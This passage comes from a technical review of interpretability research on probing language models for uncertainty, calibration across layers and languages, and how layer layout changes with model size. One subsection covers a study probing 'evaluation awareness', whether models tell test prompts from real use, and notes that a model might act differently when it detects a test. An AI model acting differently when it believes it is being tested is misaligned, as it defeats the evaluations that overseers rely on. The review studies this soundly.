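The small model's entropy was in the same range for both groups, so the probe could not simply use it to tell them apart. A threshold on that entropy had an AUC of only 0.54. Ahdritz and colleagues also balanced the groups by the token just before the prediction, because some tokens, such as a full stop, usually precede an uncertain one. A probe trained on Wikipedia still reached an AUC of 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on proceedings of the European Parliament.

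The stand-in has weaknesses. If neither model knows a fact, the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric. The method also leaves out tokens where the larger model is only moderately certain, which makes the two groups unusually distinct. When the researchers included these tokens and split the groups at 1 bit, accuracy with the 65B reference fell from the high 80s to about 75 per cent.

Success on this task also doesn't require a model to monitor its own knowledge. The tokens that only the larger model predicted confidently tended to be dates, names and technical terms. A probe could do well by detecting that the text calls for a date or a name, which usually has one right answer. The model might represent this information about the text whether or not it knew the answer.

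In a second experiment, which didn't require training a probe, Ahdritz and colleagues put a copy of the text, completed with one of the model's own guesses, before the original text. They expected the model to repeat the guess when it lacked knowledge, and to remain uncertain when the text had several plausible continuations. The lowest entropy after several such hints separated these two cases with an AUC of 0.71 in LLaMA 7B, again with the 30B model as the reference. In Pythia, the method did no better than a threshold on the original entropy.

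### One probe for each layer and question set

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, measured correctness directly. They let a model answer every question in a set and recorded whether each answer was right. For each layer ℓ, they then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state,

score = u · h(ℓ) + b

which predicts a wrong answer if the score is above zero. The direction u and the constant b are specific to one layer and one question set. The probe reads the hidden state before the model answers, so it predicts an error that the model has not yet made.

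The study tested nine models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 16 question sets about general facts, everyday reasoning, school science, mathematics and programming. The table shows the accuracy of the best layer's probe for each model, averaged over the 16 sets.

| Model | Average accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% |
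| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% |
| Mistral-7B with "I don't know" training | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.0% |

The signal is real but moderate. Cohen and colleagues compare these accuracies with a baseline of 50 per cent, which is fair only if a test set contains as many right answers as wrong ones. They report no error bars, and choosing the best of many layers can make a weak signal look stronger. Accuracy on individual test sets ranged from 44 per cent (the smallest Llama on a set of mathematics problems) to 89 per cent (the instruction-tuned Llama on another).

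In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, average accuracy was highest at layer 17, a relative depth of 0.53, and declined gradually after that. Across models, the most reliable layers were between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. This fits accounts in which a model has analysed the text by the middle layers, and contradicts the idea that this kind of uncertainty appears only in the late layers.

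In the Llama models, the probes' precision fell markedly in the last layers. Precision is the share of predicted errors that are real errors:

precision = (wrong answers that the probe flags) / (all answers that the probe flags)

If a probe flags 100 answers and 80 are wrong, its precision is 0.80. Cohen and colleagues interpret the drop in precision at late layers as a sign that late probes flag more of the incorrect answers and that the model is less confident in those layers. But by their own definition, lower precision means that a larger share of the flagged answers were right, so the late probes raised more false alarms. The drop reflects how readable the information is and doesn't directly measure the model's confidence.

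Model size made little difference. The smallest Llama's peak was about 1.1 points below the others, and the 3-billion and 8-billion models were nearly equal. Among the untuned Llama models, the averages in the table rise with size by only 1.3 points. The comparison is imperfect because the models get different questions right and wrong. A larger model gets the easy questions right, so its probe may have to distinguish among harder questions. The study can't show what happens above 14 billion parameters.

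Cohen and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised accuracy and moved its peak several layers earlier in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. They report similar benefits from training Mistral with a special token for "I don't know". The table supports the gain in accuracy only for Llama. The reported gains and the table can both be right if tuning makes the same layers work well for many question sets. The average curve over all sets would then peak at a higher accuracy, even if the best layer for each set did no better than before. Probes from the tuned models also worked better on other question sets.

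### Several kinds of uncertainty or several kinds of question

The probes trained on different question sets pointed in almost perpendicular directions, with cosine similarities often close to zero. Most also did little better than chance on question sets they weren't trained on. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model has several largely independent types of uncertainty, and suggest that inconsistencies between them could contribute to false answers.

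The low cosines are weaker evidence than they look. A probe with thousands of weights picks up some accidental patterns from its training questions. Suppose two probes share a signal s, but each also contains an accidental part that is three times as long as s and at right angles to everything else. Their cosine similarity is

|s|² / ( |s|² + 9|s|² ) = 0.1

although both detect the same thing.

The poor transfer between sets is better evidence, because accidental patterns would also hurt a probe on new questions from its own set. But accuracy depends on the constant b as well as the direction. If all the scores on a second set are 5 points higher, the probe may classify every answer as wrong and get 50 per cent accuracy on a balanced test, even if it still ranks the questions perfectly. An AUC for each pair of sets would reveal this, since AUC does not depend on b.

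Probes transferred much better between related sets. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe for each of three sets of mathematical word problems also worked on the other two. The pattern was similar for sets of factual questions, and a probe from a related set occasionally did better than the set's own. This could mean that the model has one uncertainty signal for mathematics and another for facts. It could equally mean that hard mathematics problems resemble one another, as do hard factual questions.

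### Do knowledge and confidence use the same components?

Teplica and colleagues investigated whether a model's confidence comes from the components that produce its answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions. They generated 32 answers to each question and trained a probe on the last layer to predict the share that were right. If a model gets a question right 47 per cent of the time, the probe should output 0.47.

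In one experiment, they erased the subject of a question by replacing its embeddings with zeros. They then restored the original hidden state at one position and one layer at a time. Write m for the probability of the correct first token and p for the probe's output. If the same information drives both, restoring it should move them by the same proportion:

( m(restored) − m(erased) ) / ( m(original) − m(erased) ) = ( p(restored) − p(erased) ) / ( p(original) − p(erased) )

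For example, suppose erasing the subject lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.6 to 0.2. If restoring one hidden state brings m back to 0.5, it should bring p back to 0.4. This rule explained more than 60 per cent of the variation in m in most cases.

The most important hidden states were at the subject's tokens in earlier layers and at the last token in later ones. Attention often moved the answer and the confidence information to the last token in different layers.

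One common exception occurred when the question contained its own answer, as in "What is the owner of Google Street View?" Restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer less likely but increased the probe's confidence. Teplica and colleagues suggest the model may have a mechanism to avoid copying words from the question. The probe may also have responded to the familiar name, since familiar names usually accompany correct answers.

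In another experiment, they left the question intact and switched off one attention or feed-forward block at a time. Blocks that affected accuracy also tended to affect the probe. This agreement was greater than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, but the median share of variation explained was only 33 per cent. They also switched off random groups of blocks to estimate each block's contribution, and the estimates for accuracy and confidence again agreed.

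These results are good evidence of overlap, but some of the overlap arises because switching off an early block can damage the model's general language ability, which would disturb both the answer and anything a probe reads in the last layer. Because the probe reads only that layer, the study doesn't show where confidence first becomes readable.

### Calibration in other languages

The usual measure of poor calibration, a mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, often ten, and calculate

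ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) · | accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group |

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, calculated this for multiple-choice questions in more than 100 languages, using eight model families. They used the logit lens, rather than a trained probe, to read the probability that each layer gave to the model's final answer.

At the last layer of LLaMA3, the calibration error was 4.6 per cent in English and averaged 23.1 per cent in other languages. Calibration in English improved with depth up to the last layer. In many other languages, it was best from about layer 24 of 32, then worsened towards the output. In Aya, a model designed for many languages, the best layers started at about layer 26 of 32.

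In LLaMA-3.1-70B, too, some late-intermediate layer was better calibrated than the last for most languages other than English. Averaging the better layers for each language reduced the calibration error from 23.5 to 6.1 per cent. The last layer of the small LLaMA3 was about as poorly calibrated as the 70B model's, with an average error of 22.4 per cent on the same benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues propose that the middle layers use a representation shared between languages and that the last layers adapt it to English. A layer can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 40 per cent of questions right and a layer assigns 40 per cent confidence to every answer, the layer's ECE is zero.

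In one test, LLaMA3 reasoned step by step through translations of the same mathematics problems. The researchers measured its confidence as the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens.

| Language | Accuracy | ECE at the last layer | Lowest ECE at any layer | Layer with the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 18% | 66.0% | 1.6% | 23 |
| French | 41% | 42.5% | 5.1% | 27 |
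| Thai | 41% | 42.7% | 9.0% | 27 |
| Japanese | 45% | 36.9% | 6.2% | 28 |
| Russian | 53% | 30.3% | 8.2% | 30 |
| German | 55% | 26.2% | 9.9% | 29 |
| Spanish | 55% | 26.7% | 6.0% | 29 |
| English | 64% | 18.0% | 11.9% | 29 |

The best-calibrated layer tends to be earlier when accuracy is lower. We would expect this if confidence rises through these layers, because it would match a low accuracy at an earlier layer than a high one. Accuracy and the last layer's ECE add up to between 81 and 84 per cent in every language. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, that sum is its average confidence at the last layer, which therefore hardly changed between English and Bengali.

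A layer's AUC for separating right from wrong answers does not have this problem. On the multiple-choice questions, switching from the last layer to the single best-calibrated layer raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.71 in LLaMA3 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.67 in Aya. LLaMA3's intermediate layers seem to hold better information than its last layer about which answers are right. In Aya, calibration improved mainly because the overall level of confidence changed.

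The peak also appears later with the logit lens than with the trained probes, probably because a probe can detect signs of a likely error before the model puts them in a form that the output matrix can decode.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model that contains information about its likely errors may still express too much confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to end its answers with a confidence score. If p is the stated confidence, the reward was

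2p − p² for a right answer, and −p² for a wrong one

If a model states a confidence of p and its true chance of being right is q, its expected reward is 2qp − p², which is highest when p equals q. For example, a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right earns 0.09 on average if it states 30 per cent and −0.27 if it states 90 per cent. The reward therefore favours honest estimates as well as right answers.

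Training reduced the ECE from 38.3 to 4.9 per cent, while accuracy rose only from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. The share of wrong answers in which the model's confidence was above 70 per cent fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent. Guo and colleagues label confidently wrong answers "epistemic" and hesitant ones "aleatoric". This differs from the usual definitions, under which a model that hesitates because it doesn't know a fact has epistemic uncertainty.

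They used the logit lens to see how the model arrived at its confidence score. The original model ended up putting most of the probability on high scores for both right and wrong answers. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low scores for many of the wrong answers. Otherwise, training barely changed the geometry of the hidden states at the score in any layer, or the predictions for the reasoning before it.

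Guo and colleagues consider these results consistent with the signal already being present before training, and with training changing how the late layers map it to the stated score. A similarity measure such as theirs can miss a new signal confined to a few directions, so the unchanged geometry doesn't prove that training added nothing. One of their comparison methods, a probe on the original model's hidden states, provides more direct support. It identified 86 per cent of wrong answers with a precision of 89 per cent, in a test where 73 per cent of all answers were wrong. Much of the information was therefore available before training.

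In a second form of training, Guo and colleagues rewarded the model for writing an uncertainty marker at doubtful steps in its reasoning. This time the late layers' representations diverged increasingly from those of the original model, although both forms of training had changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places. A probe around the marker still predicted wrong answers best from the middle layers, so the late layers seem to have changed to produce the marker.

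### The difficulty of the question

A probe can predict errors from features of the question, without detecting anything about the model's own state. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions about capital cities correctly, but only 10 of 100 about village mayors. A probe that detects only the topic can predict correctness with 90 per cent accuracy. Within a single topic, a probe could use the length of a problem or the obscurity of a name in the same way.

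This objection applies to Cohen and colleagues' results. They trained a separate probe for each question set, so differences between sets can't explain the results, but differences between easy and hard questions within a set could. The probes had different directions and worked mainly on related sets, as they would if each had learned what makes questions difficult in its own set. Cohen and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' statements about whether they knew an answer. The accuracy of the probes and the accuracy of the statements had correlations of 0.38 to 0.45 in three models, but both could be higher when difficulty is easy to recognise.

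The balanced tokens and entropy ranges in the study by Ahdritz and colleagues rule out some simple cues, and the transfer to code makes it unlikely that the probe relied on the subjects of Wikipedia articles. These controls don't separate the model's ignorance from signs in the text that a fact must follow. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues, a classifier that used surface features of the model's response had a precision of 75 per cent, barely above the 73 per cent from calling every answer wrong. The hidden states therefore contained more information than those features, though they could still have reflected the difficulty of the question.

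The strongest evidence that the probe reads more than a question's difficulty comes from experiments in which Teplica and colleagues switched off single blocks. The question and its difficulty stayed the same, but the model's ability to answer changed, and the probe's output tended to change with it. In 27 of the 38 combinations, the probe's average output predicted the damaged model's accuracy better than chance. A probe that read only difficulty should have given the same estimate, unless the missing block also carried information about difficulty. Some blocks probably do, since a model has to identify the subject of a question both to answer it and to estimate how obscure it is. Erasing the subject is less informative because it removes the clue to difficulty along with the answer.

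None of these studies compares a probe on the model that answers with one on a different model that only reads the questions. If the second probe predicted the first model's errors equally well, question difficulty would be enough to explain the result. Another control would be to teach the model some of the facts it lacks and check whether an existing probe's confidence scores rise only for those questions. Comparing repeated answers to one question could also hold difficulty constant. Teplica and colleagues generated 32 answers per question, but their probe reads the hidden state before the answer begins, so it can't distinguish the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

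Translations offer a similar control. The mathematics test used the same problems in every language, but accuracy ranged from 18 to 64 per cent. Confidence at the last layer was nearly constant across languages, which suggests that it did not track how well the model could solve the problems in each one. A trained probe might do better. Testing it on the same question in a language where the model succeeds and one where it fails would show whether it detects more than the question's difficulty.

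Until someone runs such controls, the peak between half and three-quarters of the depth could mean that the model represents its own chance of being right most clearly there. It could also mean that the probe estimates difficulty from the meaning of the question, which Acevedo and colleagues also found to be highly readable in the central layers.

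## How model size changes the layout

Much of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A finding about layer 17 of a 32-layer model applies to larger models only if they arrange the same information in a similar way.

### What "larger" means

A larger model usually has more layers and wider hidden states, and is often trained on more data. Any of these differences could change where information is most readable. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) lists the dimensions of four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which several studies below also use.

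| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 40 |

The 7B model has more than four times as many parameters as the 1.5B model but the same number of layers, so depth can't explain any difference between them. The 32B model has 16 more layers than the 14B model and the same number of heads.

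Extra layers may simply make a model more precise. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the part of a model's loss that depends on depth falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, probably because many layers do similar work and their errors average out. If L layers each contribute an independent estimate with error variance σ², the variance of the average is

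σ² / L

so doubling the layers halves it without adding a new kind of step.

When a model gets larger, its layout can change in three ways. The layout can stretch, so that each property stays at the same relative depth. A property can shift to a different relative depth. Or the layout can reorganise, with new peaks in readability or a new division of work between layers. The table shows where a property that is most readable at layer 12 of a 30-layer model might be most readable in a 60-layer model.

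| Outcome | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Stretch | 24 | 0.40 |
| Shift: the same number of layers from the input | 12 | 0.20 |
| Shift: the same number of layers from the output | 42 | 0.70 |
| Reorganisation | 12 and 36 | 0.20 and 0.60 |

In the Pythia models, for example, the joining of word pieces stays a fixed number of layers from the input.

### The case for stretching

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one does not. They took Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B and trained a linear map f from every layer m of the small model to every layer ℓ of the large one, which makes 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps. The error of each map was

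error(ℓ, m) = | h₁₄(ℓ) − f( h₁.₅(m) ) | / | h₁₄(ℓ) |

where h₁₄ and h₁.₅ are the hidden states of the two models. If the large model used its 20 extra layers for new kinds of processing, no layer of the small model should predict those layers well. Instead, the lowest errors formed a diagonal, with each layer of the large model matching the small model's layer at about the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the large model is more likely a stretched version of the small one.

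Both models start from the current token and end with a prediction of the next one, so their early layers should match each other, as should their late layers. This would produce a rough diagonal even if their middle layers had little in common. The error also depends mostly on the largest components of the hidden state, so a small new feature in the 14B model would hardly affect it. The maps are good evidence that the broad progression stretches, but not that every property does.

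The researchers also used interventions, mainly on Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. They skipped one layer s and measured how much this changed what each later layer ℓ added to the residual stream:

change(ℓ) = | added normally − added with s skipped | / | added normally |

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model considerably changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, although the layers in this half mattered just as much for the model's output. The late layers therefore seem to make largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

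In another version of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The logit lens predictions started to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where this effect faded. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

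This result is also relevant to distant context. If late layers at earlier positions hardly affect later tokens, most of the information that later tokens use from earlier text must be present by about the middle layer. Late layers at the later positions could still retrieve it, since the researchers skipped no layers there. But the problems were short, so the result may not hold over long distances. The researchers also skipped only one layer at a time, and several late layers might together store something that none of them stores alone.

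Csordás and colleagues found that harder problems did not draw on deeper layers. They averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the layer's influence on later tokens, and the result was about the same for easy and hard mathematics problems and for questions with different numbers of reasoning steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) suggests that this may depend on model size. In most of the smaller models, the right kind of answer to puzzles about family relations began to emerge at the same layer for all difficulty levels. In every model, it could be decoded from about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and the exact depth was consistent within each model family but differed between families.

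Hu and colleagues extended the work on depth to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using measures that can be compared across models. One is the layer where the model switches from mostly cancelling what is in the residual stream to mostly strengthening it. This is where the cosine similarity between a layer's output and the stream turns from negative to positive. Another is the layer where the distance between the logit lens prediction and the final prediction has fallen to half its maximum. The table gives both as relative depths for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics problems.

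| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening | Logit lens halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

The switch stays at nearly the same relative depth, as expected if the layout stretches with the number of layers. Hu and colleagues note a slight rise with size in the logit-lens measure. In these figures, the whole rise occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers, so width or training must explain it. From 7B to 32B, the number of layers more than doubles and the measure hardly changes. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model trained to reason at length, the measured halfway point was layer 1.

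### Grammar and sentence meaning at different sizes

These results concern how layers interact with the residual stream, but a particular kind of information could still move to different layers as models grow. In *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2026) compared what the layers represent in 43 models from ten families, with 100 million to 14 billion parameters. They used about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses and described each one by 12 features, such as the type of clause and the choice of verb.

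For every layer, they tried to predict the distance between the hidden states of two sentences from the features in which the sentences differ. If d lists those differences, the predicted distance is

D = √( dᵀ W d )

where W is a matrix of learned weights. The researchers then shuffled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. If shuffling the clause type does a lot of damage, clause type strongly shapes how that layer arranges sentences. The results for all the features make up the layer's linguistic signature.

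In all families, the features predicted distances best in the middle layers, with a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.2 near the input and output. The peak tended to come at a similar relative depth in models of different sizes from the same family, but its position differed between families. In many families, the signatures of the last layers became similar again to those of the first layers, much as token identity partly returns after the middle layers.

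Jalouzot and colleagues also compared whole models and found that release date and family best predicted which ones had similar signatures. The number of parameters, the amount of training data and the number of layers mattered less. This comparison is weaker evidence for stretching than the position of the peaks, because it used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one model's sequence of layers to best fit another's. Two models could therefore count as similar even if the same feature peaked at different depths.

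For sentence meaning, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, found much the same pattern. They learned a matrix M for each layer that makes the distance between two sentences,

| M r(1) − M r(2) |

match people's ratings of how different the sentences are in meaning, where r(1) and r(2) are the sentences' vectors. The models ranged from tiny ones to OPT with 66 billion parameters, though the largest did not take every test. Three Llama models of different sizes had similar curves, which were near zero at the bottom, high in the middle, lower after that and high again at the end. Larger models usually scored better, but their curves had much the same shape.

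The layer where the correlation peaks also depends on how many dimensions M can use. In Llama 7B, the highest correlation with people's ratings came at layer 11 with 16 dimensions, at layer 8 with 128 and at layer 2 with 4,096. To compare model sizes, Nikolaev and Padó took each layer's best result across all the numbers of dimensions they tested. If a study instead gave the probe every coordinate of each model's hidden state, larger models' probes would have more room to overfit, and the peak might move for that reason alone.

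### A property that moves towards the input

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reports the largest shift. Manek looked for the layer that best distinguishes prompts that test the model from prompts in real use. This distinction matters to developers because a model might behave differently when it detects a test.

| Model | AUC at the best layer | Relative depth of the best layer |
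|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.43 |

In Qwen2.5, the best layer moves from the top of the model at 1.5B and 3B parameters to the very bottom at 14B and 32B. Gemma 2 also peaks earliest in its largest model, while the two small Llama models peak nearer the middle. Manek cautiously suggests that small models may build the distinction from local cues, while large ones may represent it early as a property of the whole prompt.

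The way Manek built the probe suggests a simpler explanation. It has three steps:

1. Take 203 pairs of artificial prompts that end in an answer, such as the letter A or B. One answer in each pair stands for a test and the other for real use.
2. At each layer, average the hidden states of the answer tokens for each label. The difference between the two averages is the probe's direction.
3. For each of 400 new prompts, measure how far every token points in that direction, and average the results.

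In the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, the best layer's relative depth of 0.021 corresponds to layer 1 (1/48). Manek recorded hidden states as they enter each layer, so the layer 1 state is the embedding, which does not depend on context. The average over a prompt therefore depends only on which tokens it contains and how often each appears, not on how the words fit together.

The probe's direction is also uninformative at this layer. An answer letter's embedding depends only on the letter, so the difference between the averages can reflect only how often each letter went with each label. If such a direction still separates the new prompts with an AUC of 0.75, the two groups probably differ in wording. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the best layer is layer 2, whose input has passed through only one layer.

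Manek's test found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark, but that doesn't rule out differences in vocabulary. A classifier that only counts words would be a direct check, as would prompts with nearly identical wording. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built pairs with nearly identical wording for other properties because wording alone is enough to predict the label in many public safety datasets. For example, they paired the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one that names the Marine Corps, the right answer for someone else.

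Reporting only the best layer can also exaggerate a shift. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.75 at layer 1 and 0.74 at layer 45, and another has the reverse. Their curves are almost the same, but the best layer moves from one end of the network to the other. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.02, so differences this small could be due to chance.

### Smaller shifts

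The best layer for probing whether an answer is correct changes less with model size. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, these probes worked best between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers, and size had little effect. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three Qwen3 models at two token positions. At one position, the best layer was typically layer 19 of 28 in the 0.6B model, 25 of 36 in the 8B model and 53 of 64 in the 32B model. The relative depth was greater in the largest model (0.68, 0.69 and 0.83), but the distance from the last layer was similar in all three (9, 11 and 11 layers).

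The best layer for correctness might therefore stay a fixed distance from the output, as word joining stays a fixed distance from the input. The evidence for this comes mainly from the 32B model, because results from the two smaller models are equally consistent with a layout that stretches with depth. The best layer also depended on the topic of the questions. It was typically 15 layers from the end for general knowledge and 9 for medicine, a larger difference than the one between model sizes.

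Other model families don't show a trend. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes for false answers worked best at 45 per cent of the depth in Pythia-160M, at the embedding in Pythia-410M, at 47 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and at 25 per cent in Pythia-6.9B. The paper describes the Pythia-410M result as a possible error.

None of these comparisons fully isolates size from the other differences between models. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026) came closer in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models*. They trained three models, with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 150 million tokens, and asked whether a model gives phrases such as "pick up" their own representation.

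At each layer, they trained a probe to recognise "up" as an ordinary preposition and applied it to "up" in such phrases. A low score means that "up" has become less like the preposition. They then tested whether the score falls as the phrase becomes more predictable,

predictability = log( times the verb precedes "up" / times it does not )

Predictable phrases diverged from the preposition in early layers of the 1.3B model, but later in the smaller models. Larger models may combine familiar words in earlier layers. But also training the probe on "up" inside words such as "cup" made the effect of predictability disappear in the 125M model and reverse in the 1.3B model. The evidence for the shift is therefore tentative at best, and models trained on so little text may not be typical.

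### New peaks

Bogdan found two peaks for relations between words in an 80-layer Llama model but not in a 28-layer one, which is the main sign that larger models may organise their layers differently. By comparison, in Nikolaev and Padó's sentence probes, accuracy fell, rose, fell again and peaked near the end in nearly all the OPT models, whatever their size. The exception was the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, where accuracy rose fairly steadily with depth.

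Repeated peaks therefore don't require a very large model. These probes measured a different property, the similarity of whole sentences, but the result makes it harder to attribute Bogdan's second peak to size. Testing Llama models between 3 and 70 billion parameters would show whether a new peak appears at some size or a single peak gradually splits.

### Better predictions without a new layout

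A property can become easier to read in larger models without moving. Wu and Wei measured how often a probe that reads all layers at once ranks a true and a false statement in the wrong order. With a million labels, this error fell from 0.18 in Qwen2.5-0.5B to 0.056 in Qwen2.5-72B. It roughly followed

error = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions, so each doubling in size cuts the error by about 14 per cent. Because the probe combines every layer, the result says nothing about where the information is.

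Comparing layers across models of different sizes can mislead when the probes have few labels. The probe on the smallest model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its best performance, while the probe on the largest needed only 240. With a few hundred labels each, the small model's probe will be further from its best performance, and some of that model's layers may look uninformative only because the probe had too little data.

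Larger models also make different predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared more than 1,400 saved versions of language models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with n-gram statistics. These statistics estimate a word's probability from how often it follows the preceding n − 1 words. A 1-gram uses only the word's overall frequency, while a 5-gram uses the four words before it.

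During training, the models' predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-grams and then longer n-grams. The predictions later diverged from the shorter n-grams, and diverged more in larger models. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may have to rely more on such simple patterns, while large ones can learn more complex relations between words.

The researchers compared only output probabilities, so this is not evidence that larger models represent longer contexts in their later layers. A model could make the same predictions whether it combined the words in layer 5 or in layer 50. The n-grams were also at most five words long, so even the longest cover only local context.

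### What has been tested

The table summarises the evidence on size for each kind of information.

| Property | Sizes compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Joining of word pieces | Pythia, 410M to 6.9B | Same layer number, so an earlier relative depth in deeper models |
| Word identity | 25 models of several sizes | Prominent in early layers |
| Grammar within a sentence | 43 models, 100M to 14B | Stretches within a family |
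| Similarity of sentence meaning | Llama and OPT, several sizes | Mostly stretches; the smallest OPT model differs |
| Relations between words | Llama, 3B and 70B | Possible reorganisation |
| Refinement of the next-token prediction | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 32B | Stretches |
| Whether an answer is correct | Up to 14B in several families; Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | Little change up to 14B, then perhaps later |
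| Test or real use | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B; Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Shifts earlier, perhaps because of wording |
| Distant context | No controlled series | Unknown |

The entry for word identity comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which also reports that a word's identity becomes harder for a linear probe to recover in deeper layers, while grammatical endings remain readable in every layer. Word form influenced similarity in models of every size tested.

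The entry for next-token prediction covers only the depth at which the logit lens approaches the final output. No study here compares how well next-token entropy can be predicted from the layers of different-sized models in the same family. So entropy could become predictable earlier in larger models even if the final adjustments stay at the same relative depth.

The evidence on model size is weakest for distant context. The map of retrieval heads across layers covers two versions of one 30-billion-parameter model. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) compares four models, but all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) is more controlled, but its models all have 0.6 billion parameters and differ in the width of their heads. The number of retrieval heads hardly changed with head width, although models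 with wider heads had fewer heads overall. A similar experiment that added layers could show whether retrieval heads keep their relative depth or stay a fixed number of layers from the input or output.

Evidence from the most capable models is also scarce. Outside researchers can't record the hidden states of closed models, and the lens readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cover a single size. Some studies include open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, but not smaller versions trained the same way. The trends in the table therefore mostly come from models with at most 72 billion parameters, and they may not continue in larger ones.
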